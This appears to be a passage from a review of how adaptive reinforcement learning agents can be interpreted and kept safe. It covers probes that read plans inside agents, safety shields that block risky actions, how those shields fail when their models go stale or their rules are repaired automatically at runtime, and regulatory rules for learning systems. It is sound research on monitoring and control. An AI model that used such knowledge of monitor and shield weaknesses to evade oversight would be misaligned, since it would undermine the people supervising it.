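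The Dagstuhl group wanted similarly selective explanations. But this approach relies on the model to tell which situations are routine. A road that has become slippery may look normal on camera, so the car might skid with no written reasoning to consult.

Other developers are replacing written reasoning altogether. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 130 methods that give driving models some form of intermediate reasoning. They think language is useful mainly because people can read it, check it against traffic rules and use it to explain decisions to passengers. Its main weakness is that it is only loosely connected to action, because words describe distances and movements indirectly. For instance, "trash bin" and "stalled car" have very different meanings, but a driver has to avoid both in the same way.

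Many newer methods therefore reason with predicted images, maps of occupied space or internal numbers. OneVL, a model in the review, condenses its reasoning into six internal codes. It scored 88.8 on a planning benchmark and took 4.5 seconds, while a comparable model that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.3 and took 6.6 seconds. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training. If they are right, the models that people most want to understand may write little or nothing while driving, and people will have to interpret their internal activity instead.

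### Finding a plan inside a trained agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. The agent was a recurrent neural network that had learned by trial and error over 250 million steps. It had no built-in model of the game and no search program.

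The network has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers contain the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never.

They tested this guess with probes. A probe is a very simple classifier that calculates a score for each possible answer $k$:

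$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for a square, and $w_k$ is the list of 32 weights the probe has learned for answer $k$. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. With five answers, it has only 160 weights, so it can't do much calculation of its own. If the probe predicts the agent's moves well, the network has probably already computed them.

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes given only the contents of the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could also watch the routes develop. In one puzzle, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way, and a moment later showed it taking a longer route that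 worked.

A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so successful predictions don't prove that the arrows guide the agent. To find out, Bush and colleagues changed the activity while the agent was playing. They added the weights for a chosen answer to the numbers for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They used puzzles with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long route pointing toward it. If the arrows are the agent's plan, it should now take the long route and still solve the puzzle. In half of the puzzles, the two routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, the researchers also added random weights of a similar size.

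| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each rate covers 200 puzzles, which the researchers made by rotating and mirroring 25 originals. The effect of random weights varied a lot between sets. Even so, the results for the agent's own route are strong evidence that the arrows influence its moves. The evidence for box routes is weaker, especially in the first layer.

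For this agent, the method gives people much of what they want from an explanation. Someone watching the arrows can see many moves in advance where the agent is likely to go, and can see its plan change before it acts on the new one. The arrows are sometimes wrong, more often about the agent's own steps than about the boxes.

Doing the same for a car will be harder. Bush and colleagues had to guess what to look for, which was fairly easy in Sokoban because the network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square. The agent also received a tidy description of the board rather than camera images. The researchers found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. A driving model is far larger, and its plans may involve things that nobody has thought to train a probe for.

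### When the network adapts but its weights stay the same

A further difficulty arises when a network adapts in its running memory. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy of such an agent as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's fixed weights and $C_t$ for the context, which can include earlier observations, actions and rewards. As the context changes, the agent can respond differently to the same observation. Two robots with identical weights may behave differently in the same aisle because they had different experiences that morning.

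*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) shows how much an agent can adapt in this way. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, with reinforcement learning to play Frozen Lake, a game in which the player has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. The agent can't see the map, so it has to work out a safe route from its earlier attempts, which stay in its context.

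After the agent had made 30 attempts, Rentschler and Roberts changed the map's holes, grid size, and start and goal positions without telling it. On average over 50 trials, the agent's reward dropped and then rose again to almost its previous level.

The old attempts can also mislead the agent. As Run and Ding point out, evidence from an earlier regime may be useless or harmful after a change, and then become useful again if that regime returns. To understand the agent's behavior, people would need to know which parts of its context it is relying on. Developers could delete some old attempts from the context and check whether the agent's next action changes. This would show whether the action depends on those attempts, but not how the network uses them.

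A probe can become unreliable for a similar reason. Suppose researchers train a probe to predict whether an agent in Balloch's test world is about to open the door, during a period when the yellow key opens it. The probe is almost always right, but it may have learned only to detect the yellow key, since an agent holding that key can always open the door. When the blue key becomes the right one, the agent adapts after a few failures. The probe might then wrongly predict that the agent will open the door whenever it happens to pick up the yellow key, and miss the times when it is about to use the blue key.

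Bush and colleagues came close to testing whether an analysis still works after the environment changes. They trained their probes on ordinary Sokoban puzzles, then used them on puzzles where a wall appeared or disappeared during play. In all five examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the arrows switched to another route. In five examples where removing a wall opened a shorter route, the arrows switched to it three times and stayed on the old route twice.

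These examples suggest that probes can keep working after some changes, but the researchers designed the ten puzzles by hand and did not measure how accurate the probes were in them. The rules of the game also stayed the same, since a wall stopped a box both before and after the change. The yellow and blue keys are a harder case because the same object has a different effect after the change.

Rentschler and Roberts changed the regime so that the agent had to learn a new route, but they studied only its behavior. Run and Ding recommend measures for such agents that are also about behavior, including how quickly the agents recover after a change and how sensitive they are to outdated context. In a direct test, researchers would train probes in one regime, change the rules, and let the agent adapt with its weights fixed. They would then measure how well the old probes still predict the agent's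 moves, and whether adding the old probes' weights to its activity still changes what it does.

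## Fourth view: limit and check adaptation instead of reading it

Supporters of the fourth view want to decide what the system must never do and have a separate program block any action that would break this limit, so that safety doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret the policy. The policy can adapt freely within the limit. In the warehouse example with 960 rules, a person needs more than five hours to read how the robot behaves, but the limit "Never drive off the loading dock" takes a few seconds to read and is the same in all 64 regimes.

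Researchers call the blocking program a shield. Its main advantage, as *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) points out, is that it can protect any agent, however it is built and whether or not it learns. Regulators mostly prefer a related strategy of restricting the adaptation itself, so that the system changes only in ways someone has checked beforehand.

### How a shield works

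Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, described two places to put a shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards and correct it only if it would break the safety rule. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the list of safe actions as follows:

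1. Model the part of the world that matters for safety as a Markov decision process. The model can leave out the rest of the task.
2. For every state and action, calculate the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next $h$ steps, assuming that the system takes the safest available action at every later step.
3. While the system runs, block every action whose risk is above a chosen limit. If every action is above it, allow only the safest one.

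The calculation in step 2 works backwards from the last step:

$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} \text{risk}_{h-1}(s',a')$$

The risk is 1 in an unsafe state, and 0 in any other state once no steps remain.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot moves around a sloping loading dock, represented as a grid of three rows and ten columns with a drop below the bottom row. The robot can move up, down, left or right, but with probability 0.1 it slides one square down instead. The shield limits the risk of falling within three moves to 5%. The column doesn't affect this risk, so the shield's model includes only the three rows, although the policy also needs the columns to guide the robot to its parcels.

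Suppose the robot moves left in the middle row. With probability 0.9 it stays in that row, where the risk over the remaining two moves is 1%. With probability 0.1 it slides into the bottom row, where that risk is 10%. The total risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, so the shield allows the move. The table gives all the results, including those for a wet floor, where the probability of sliding is 0.3.

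| Row and move | Risk, dry floor | Allowed? | Risk, wet floor | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top: up, left or right | 0.1% | Yes | 2.7% | Yes |
| Top: down | 1.0% | Yes | 9.0% | No |
| Middle: up | 1.0% | Yes | 9.0% | Only as the safest move |
| Middle: left or right | 1.9% | Yes | 15.3% | No |
| Middle: down | 10.0% | No | 30.0% | No |
| Bottom: up | 10.9% | Only as the safest move | 36.3% | Only as the safest move |
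| Bottom: left or right | 19.0% | No | 51.0% | No |
| Bottom: down | 100% | No | 100% | No |

If the policy tries to move down from the middle row to fetch a parcel, the shield blocks that move and the policy takes its best remaining option. Developers could retrain the policy every night without recalculating the table, because the table depends on the floor, not the policy.

The limit covers only the next three moves, so small risks can add up over a working day. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the length of this lookahead can matter. An agent had to choose between two 100-step roads, a safe one and one that gave a higher reward but carried a small risk at every step. When the shield had a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the agent learned to take the risky road and had a 40% chance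 of ending up in an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road.

### When the shield's own model is out of date

A shield can be wrong about the world in the same way as a policy. If the loading dock gets wet and nobody updates the shield, it still lets the robot move left in the middle row, because it puts the risk at 1.9%. The real risk is 15.3%, three times the limit.

One response is to let the shield learn the probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues count how often each action leads to each result, turn the counts into a range of plausible probabilities, and periodically recompute the shield. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. In a simulated task with checkpoints near a gravity well, an agent without a shield learned a policy that was unsafe in 99% of episodes. With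 a cautious learned shield, about 4% of episodes were unsafe, similar to the result with a shield that knew the true probabilities. But the agent earned less than half the reward it earned with the fully informed shield.

A cautious shield can also block the experience it needs to improve. On 5% of steps, Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent pick a random action, even if the shield would block it. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would sometimes have to go near the drop to find out how slippery it is there.

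Their method also assumes that the true probabilities stay constant, so it is better at correcting an initial lack of knowledge than at tracking a change. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 moves on a dry floor and slid 100 times, and then makes 100 moves on a wet floor and slides 30 times. A simple count gives a sliding probability of 130 in 1,100, or about 12%, when the real probability is now 30%. The shield would still allow sideways moves in the middle row. Giving recent moves more weight would help, but the estimate would then rest on less data.

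Sometimes the shield's rules are wrong, not just its numbers. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must stay off after methane appears, because running it could cause an explosion. The shield's design assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield's behavior is undefined.

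Georgescu and colleagues added a program that detects broken assumptions and pauses the agent when it finds one. A second program then searches for a small change to the written rules that makes them consistent with what happened. In the mine, it changed the first rule so that the pump has to run after high water only if there is no methane. In tests where the two hazards could coincide, the agent with this repair program always obeyed the rules, and an agent with a fixed shield never did. The two agents earned similar rewards.

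"Obeyed the rules" here means obeyed the repaired rules, which are weaker than the originals. The repair avoids explosions by allowing the mine to fill with water while methane is present. That may well be the right choice, and people can at least read it in the new rule, but a program made it while the system was running. The mine's owners might want to approve such a change first.

### Making the shield readable

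A shield can be as hard to read as the policy it restricts, since it is usually a long table of states and allowed actions. Rieder and colleagues turn this table into a series of small decision trees. The top tree sorts situations into four categories:

- Safe: every action is within the risk limit.
- Critical: some actions are within it.
- Dangerous: no action is within it, but nothing bad has happened yet.
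- Unsafe: the system has already broken the safety rule.

On the dry loading dock, the top row is safe, the middle row critical, the bottom row dangerous and the drop unsafe. On the wet floor, the top row becomes critical and the middle row dangerous.

A second tree, available on request, shows which actions the shield allows in that category and why. A third shows what could happen if a blocked action were taken. In one example, a car is 4 meters from an obstacle. The first tree classifies this as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 meters. The second shows that only braking is safe at less than 5 meters. The third shows that if the car keeps its speed, it will be 2 meters away after one step, and even braking will then be too late.

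Rieder and colleagues tested the method on grids with slippery ice, a simulated highway and a taxiing aircraft. For a three-lane highway on which the car could change speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single decision tree for the whole table had 555 nodes, while the top tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged 45. At ten seconds per node, the single tree would take about an hour and a half to read, and the top tree plus one second-level tree would take about 17 minutes. The advantage disappeared in the simplest highway scenario, where the single tree and the top tree each had seven nodes.

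Computing a shield took at most 50 seconds in the highway tests, and learning a tree took at most 17 seconds, so developers could produce new explanations soon after they updated the model. But, as with VIPER, a new tree may look very different from the one people already know. Rieder and colleagues measured readability only by tree size and left a user study for future work.

### When the world changes faster than the system can adapt

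Even a system that adapts well may be unsafe while it is still adapting. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes restricting the system to more cautious actions when it predicts a change that is probably too big for its policy to adapt to in time. The proposal does not limit how fast the policy itself may change.

A neural network summarizes recent experience as a list of numbers, and another predicts what that list will be a short time later. The distance between the two lists, $A$, measures how much the environment is about to change. From earlier runs, Tomashevskiy estimates the largest change from which the system usually recovers in time, $C$. If $A$ is greater than $C$, the normal risk limit $\tau_0$ becomes stricter:

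$$\tau = \tau_0 - \lambda\left(\frac{A}{C} - 1\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the limit tightens. With invented values of $\tau_0 = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a predicted change 1.5 times what the system can handle lowers the limit to 0.075. A shield then blocks any action with a higher predicted risk. The system can also use the same signal in training, as a penalty for risky actions.

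Tomashevskiy tested this on simulated cars merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept changing. The table shows how often the cars were in an unsafe state in two periods after a change.

| Method | First 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Penalty in training | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Shield | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% |

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the improvement came from predicting the change. The tests didn't include an ordinary shield with a constant limit, so much of the benefit may come simply from having a shield. The traffic also had a 50% chance of changing at every step. As Tomashevskiy acknowledges, further changes can occur within each period, so the figures don't measure recovery from a single change. The paper also doesn't fully analyze how well the cars still did their task,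 and a very cautious car could avoid most risks by hardly moving.

### Changes that ordinary behavior cannot reveal

All of these methods need some sign that the world has changed, and sometimes there isn't one. Suppose a warehouse robot uses its rear brake only on ramps and has spent the past month on a level floor. If the brake fails, nothing the robot does or observes will change until it is next sent down a ramp.

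Nguyen and Huynh (2026) call this a dormant change in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*. Every possible sequence of observations is as likely with the fault as without it, so no amount of passive monitoring can detect it. The before-and-after comparisons of the second view would also find no difference if they covered only the current task. To detect the fault, the system has to test the part deliberately.

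In their method, the system sends short test signals to its motors and compares the responses with those it would expect from a healthy motor and a weakened one. Once it has a likely culprit, it uses a few more tests to estimate how much strength that motor has left. It then adjusts its policy for each task it might get next, and predicts the policy's average return $\mu$ and the uncertainty of that prediction, $\sigma$. From these it calculates a return that the policy should reach with probability of at least $1-\alpha$:

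$$L = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

If $L$ is below the minimum for the task, the system uses a safe fallback instead. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the square root is 3. A policy with $\mu = 0.90$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ has $L = 0.75$, which is enough if the minimum is 0.70. With $\sigma = 0.10$, $L$ falls to 0.60 and the system uses the fallback, although the expected average return is the same.

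The tests found the fault about 99% of the time in simulated hopping and swimming robots, 75% in the half-cheetah and only 17% in a humanoid, which has far more motors to test. The system found about 20% of faults when it could run only two tests before its next task, and 48% when it could run four. The guarantee is also less reliable than the formula suggests, since about 15% of the certificates were wrong in one set of experiments. The method assumes that at most one part has changed and that developers know which parts to test.

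Even so, Nguyen and Huynh's basic point seems right, and it applies beyond motors. Waymo's remote staff probably responded quickly on most days before the power cut, so ordinary records would not have shown how slowly they would respond if hundreds of cars requested help at once, though a drill might have.

### What regulators require

Regulators have long approved machines by testing a fixed design, and they have mostly tried to keep doing so. In March 2024, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The guidance covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, so the model used in flight is the one they tested. It excludes models that keep learning in service.

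The environment can still change after a model is frozen. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how operators will detect changes in data and declining performance. A frozen model's behavior can also change if it is a recurrent network, because it can still adapt through its running memory. Regulators who want constant behavior would have to limit that memory too.

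US medical-device guidance allows more change. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain a model on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version passes the tests in the plan.

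The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Normally, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Three articles then set requirements that bear on adaptation:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organizations that use a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any changes that the provider has planned in advance.
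- Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its capacities and limits, notice unexpected behavior, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

None of these articles requires a readable policy. But Article 14 requires more than a shield, because a person can't notice unexpected behavior without some idea of what to expect.

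These requirements do not apply yet. The EU published a regulation amending the Act on July 24, 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates for high-risk systems: December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. Aircraft and cars come mainly under their own safety laws, which have to take the Act's requirements into account. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for doing this in aviation.

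### The objection from unforeseen hazards

Critics object that a limit protects people only from hazards that somebody thought to include. Waymo's confirmation rule worked much like a shield whose cautious fallback was to stand still. Standing still may have prevented crashes, but it wasn't safe for anyone waiting for the ambulance that was delayed during the power cut.

Supporters reply that readable policies have the same gap, because people who don't foresee a hazard won't write a rule for it either. They can add that a limit is much shorter than a policy and stays the same while the policy adapts, so people have more time to look for what it leaves out. This assumes that people can check formal specifications at all. The reply is convincing for dangers that are easy to define, such as collisions and falls, but weaker when the harm depends on circumstances. For example, stopping in the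 road is usually the safest thing a self-driving car can do in a situation it can't handle, but it is hard to list every case in which it isn't.

Like readable rules, a shield depends on perception. If the robot on the dry loading dock is in the middle row but its camera places it in the top row, the shield will let it move down, because it calculates the risk as 1% when the real risk is 10%.

The other objection is that an operator can't learn from a limit why the system acts as it does. The trees that Rieder and colleagues build explain why the shield blocks an action, but not why the policy selects one allowed action over another. In the top row of the dry dock, the shield allows all four moves, so if the robot drives back and forth there all afternoon, the trees can't explain why. Supporters would say this is acceptable because the robot is not in danger. A worker beside the robot may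 agree, but a supervisor who has to decide whether the robot is broken needs to know more.

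## Do readable policies cope better with change?

Supporters often argue that readable policies also cope better when the environment changes. A short program can use only a few facts about its surroundings, so it has fewer chances to rely on something that is true only in its training environment. In the racing simulator TORCS, for example, the programs that Verma and colleagues found could complete tracks they had not trained on, while the neural networks crashed.

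Critics reply that readable policies give up performance, so they may just be keeping a larger share of a lower score. They also argue that the advantage comes from something that tends to accompany readable policies, such as simpler inputs or more cautious behavior, and that a neural network could have it too. Most experiments on this question train a policy in one environment and then test it in a changed one without further training.

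### Altered Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran the broadest of these tests. They made more than 200 variants of over 30 old Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. Most variants only change how a game looks or make it easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variant all the cars stand still. If an agent plays the original well but fails at an easier version, it has probably learned something other than what its designers intended.

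The agents trained only on the original games. Some were neural networks that received the screen as pixels, and others received information about the objects on it. The readable agents were SCoBots, which base every decision on named concepts and, in this study, choose actions with decision trees.

To check that the variants were not harder than the originals, Blüml and colleagues also tested people on 15 games and one variant of each. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variant for 15 minutes each. (The paper gives the number of people as 128 in one place and 134 in another.) Average scores were higher on the variant in 13 of the games. They were slightly lower in a game about robbing banks, where the variant adds police cars, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

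Every type of agent did worse overall on the variants. SCoBots had the smallest drop, at 20%. Agents trained with the IMPALA method used a more complex neural network than the other pixel-based agents. They lost more than half of their score in 10 of the 15 games, but their average score on the variants was still above human level.

Those two results for IMPALA are compatible, because an agent that falls from five times the human score to twice that score has lost 60% but is still above human level. "Human level" here means what professional game testers scored on the original games, since the study has no scores for them on the variants.

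The table shows some scores before and after the change. PPO is the standard training method used as a comparison for the written Atari programs.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 |
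| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 21 → 21 |

SCoBots kept their losses below 30% in 9 of the 15 games, but did about as badly as the neural networks in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. Like the other object-based agents, they failed on most changes to gameplay. A policy with a small percentage drop also isn't necessarily the best one after the change. In Breakout, SCoBots lost nothing, but IMPALA still scored more than three times as much as they did after losing three quarters of its points.

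Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them, so these results probably overstate how fragile the agents are in general. The 20% figure comes from a wider set of about 30 variants in 17 games.

A network that fails on a variant may still be able to learn it. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier set of variants in *HackAtari* and also trained new agents directly on them. In a boxing game, a PPO agent's score fell from 91 to 2 when its character could punch with only one arm, but an agent trained on the one-armed version scored 82. There were exceptions, such as Kangaroo without enemies, where PPO scored 0 even after training on that version. The new agents started from scratch, so these results don't show how quickly an existing agent would adapt.

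### The effect of simpler inputs

SCoBots can ignore some changes because of what their inputs leave out, regardless of how they choose actions. The inputs don't include color, so a red ball makes no difference. In the same Breakout test, a neural network that saw objects only as silhouettes was about as stable, scoring 259 points before the change and 256 after it, roughly 12 times SCoBots' score.

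Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of the inputs. They trained the same neural network on 13 Atari games with two ways of describing each object. One gave its position on the screen, and the other gave its position relative to the player's character:

$$\Delta p = p_{\text{object}} - p_{\text{player}}$$

Suppose the player is at (40, 60) and a prize is at (45, 60), five pixels to the right. If both are instead on another platform, at (90, 120) and (95, 120), their screen positions are different, but the prize's position relative to the player is still (5, 0). A network that takes relative positions as input therefore has to learn the right response only once.

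On the altered games, the network that used screen positions lost 30% of its score, while the one that used relative positions lost only 4%. The second network also played better before the change, with a typical score of 1.10 times the human level, compared with 0.54 for the first. Neither network is readable, so the improvement can't come from readability.

SCoBots also choose actions from relations such as the distance between two objects, and these inputs may well explain much of their small drop. But the 4% and 20% figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different sets of games and different measures.

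One result could suggest that the readable form itself helps. When the cars stopped in Freeway, a neural network given a list of objects and their positions fell from 31 points to 0, while SCoBots improved from 30 to 41. But the network's list did not include the relations that SCoBots calculate, so the two differed in their inputs as well as their form.

Simpler inputs also depend on human judgment. Derstroff and colleagues usually measured positions relative to the player's character, but in a table-football simulator, where the agent controls 11 figures, they measured them relative to the ball. If the environment changed so that another object mattered most, a person might have to choose a new reference point, much as a person has to revise the sketch that limits a program search.

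### The effect of cautious driving

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the TORCS programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained neural networks with a reward that makes speed less attractive. With slightly simplified notation, the reward at each step is

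$$r = v\,\bigl(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the car's distance from the center line. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$, and the cautious version uses $\beta = 0.5$.

Suppose the car is pointing straight along the track at $d = 0.6$. With $\beta = 1$, the reward is $0.4v$, so driving faster increases it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reward is $-0.1v$, so driving faster lowers it. The cautious reward therefore favors slowing down whenever the car drifts too far from the center.

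The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. The networks and programs were trained on either G-Track-1 or Aalborg, and the two tracks listed below each training track were new to them.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 learned it |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
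| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 learned it |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | All 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | All 4 |

This is good evidence that neural networks can transfer to new tracks, and that the original reward was a large part of the problem. On the harder set of tracks, the cautious networks were even faster than the programs, by 14 seconds on Aalborg and 33 seconds on Ruudskogen.

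But the programs still look more reliable. All three that Verma and colleagues tested finished the new tracks, while most of the cautious networks never learned to complete a lap of their training track. Developers can discard those networks before using them, so they mainly waste training time. It is more worrying that about a quarter of the networks that had mastered G-Track-1 failed on G-Track-2, and nearly a third failed on E-Road. The perfect result on the last two tracks comes from only four networks.

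Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also stop transferring if a search could find ones that earned more of the original reward. On this account, being too simple to specialize fully in their training track helped the programs transfer. The researchers didn't test this conjecture, but it is plausible. If it is right, better methods for finding fast programs could make those programs more fragile.

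### Larger grids and tighter parking spaces

The same researchers also looked at Karel, a grid world in which a simple robot moves, turns and handles markers. The policies were trained on 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 grids and then had to do the same tasks on 100 by 100 grids. The table shows their average returns on the large grids. The best possible return is 1. The programs come from LEAPS, an earlier method.

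| Task | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with memory that sees nearby squares | Simple network that sees nearby squares and its last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Top up markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Collect markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

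The simple network did at least as well as the programs on every task. Seeing less helped because it ruled out solutions that work only on a small grid. In a maze, for instance, an agent that sees only nearby squares can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. The agent also needs to know its last action, because a step on a staircase can look the same on the way up and on the way down.

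Limited inputs were not enough on their own. The network with memory also saw only nearby squares, but it often failed to learn even the small grids. So ease of training seems to matter as well as simple inputs.

A third task, leaving a parking space, was hard for both kinds of policy. The space between the other cars was 12 to 13.5 units long in training and only 11 to 12 in the test. The programs' success rate fell from 26% to 16%. The neural networks' rate fell much further, from 86% to 18%, but was still slightly higher than the programs'. However, 2 of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions in the test, and none of the 15 networks did. Someone who needs one policy that always works might therefore prefer to train many programs and keep the best.

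Despite these results, Rajabpour and colleagues think the usual benchmarks undervalue programs. They want tests that require skills that are hard for neural networks to learn, such as keeping an ordered list of places still to explore. For example, they built mazes with wide corridors, where following a wall is not enough. A language model wrote a program that used breadth-first search, a standard method that explores all the nearest squares before moving outward. The program solved every maze, including those of 100 by 100 squares. A neural network with memory averaged about 0.1 even on the 20-by-20 mazes it trained on.

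Breadth-first search works on a map of any size, so this shows something programs can clearly do well. But the comparison has the same weakness that Rajabpour and colleagues found in earlier work. Their program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, while the problem they describe lets an agent sense only the squares around it. They also acknowledge that the search has to "jump around" between distant squares, which a real robot can't do without a map.

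### How much performance readable policies give up

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between readability and performance. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of four kinds: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, decision trees whose questions combine several inputs, and very small neural networks.

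They rewrote each policy as plain Python with every calculation spelled out. They then measured how long a computer took to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

The type of policy that gave the best trade-off depended on the task. It was a tree in Pong and a small neural network in a simulated moon landing. In Pong, policies had to be fairly simple to reach the target score. None of the small policies reached the target in Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numbers describing each state. Across all the tasks, the number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

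For decision trees, the cost varies a lot between tasks. Ringer and Tokic compared their trees, before pruning them, with the neural networks they were copied from:

| Task | Neural network | Tree with up to 1,024 endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Moon landing, on/off engines | 149 | 233 |

The tree did better than the network it was trained to copy in the moon-landing task, possibly because the network had specialized too much and the tree couldn't reproduce all of its behavior. When Ringer and Tokic pruned the trees further, rewards fell in most tasks, and they fell sharply once the trees were below a certain size.

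Some of the loss may come from copying a network rather than from using a tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly with reinforcement learning. Its trees averaged only 50.5 nodes after pruning, and on several tasks they earned much higher rewards than trees from other methods.

These losses were measured in environments that stayed the same, so a developer incurs them before any change happens. In half-cheetah, the tree earns 56% of the network's reward, so even a change that did not harm the tree would have to cut the network's reward by more than 44% before the tree earned more. Drops that large were common in the altered Atari games, but a developer who cares only about reward and expects rare or mild changes would still do better with the network.

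### Separating readable form, simpler inputs and caution

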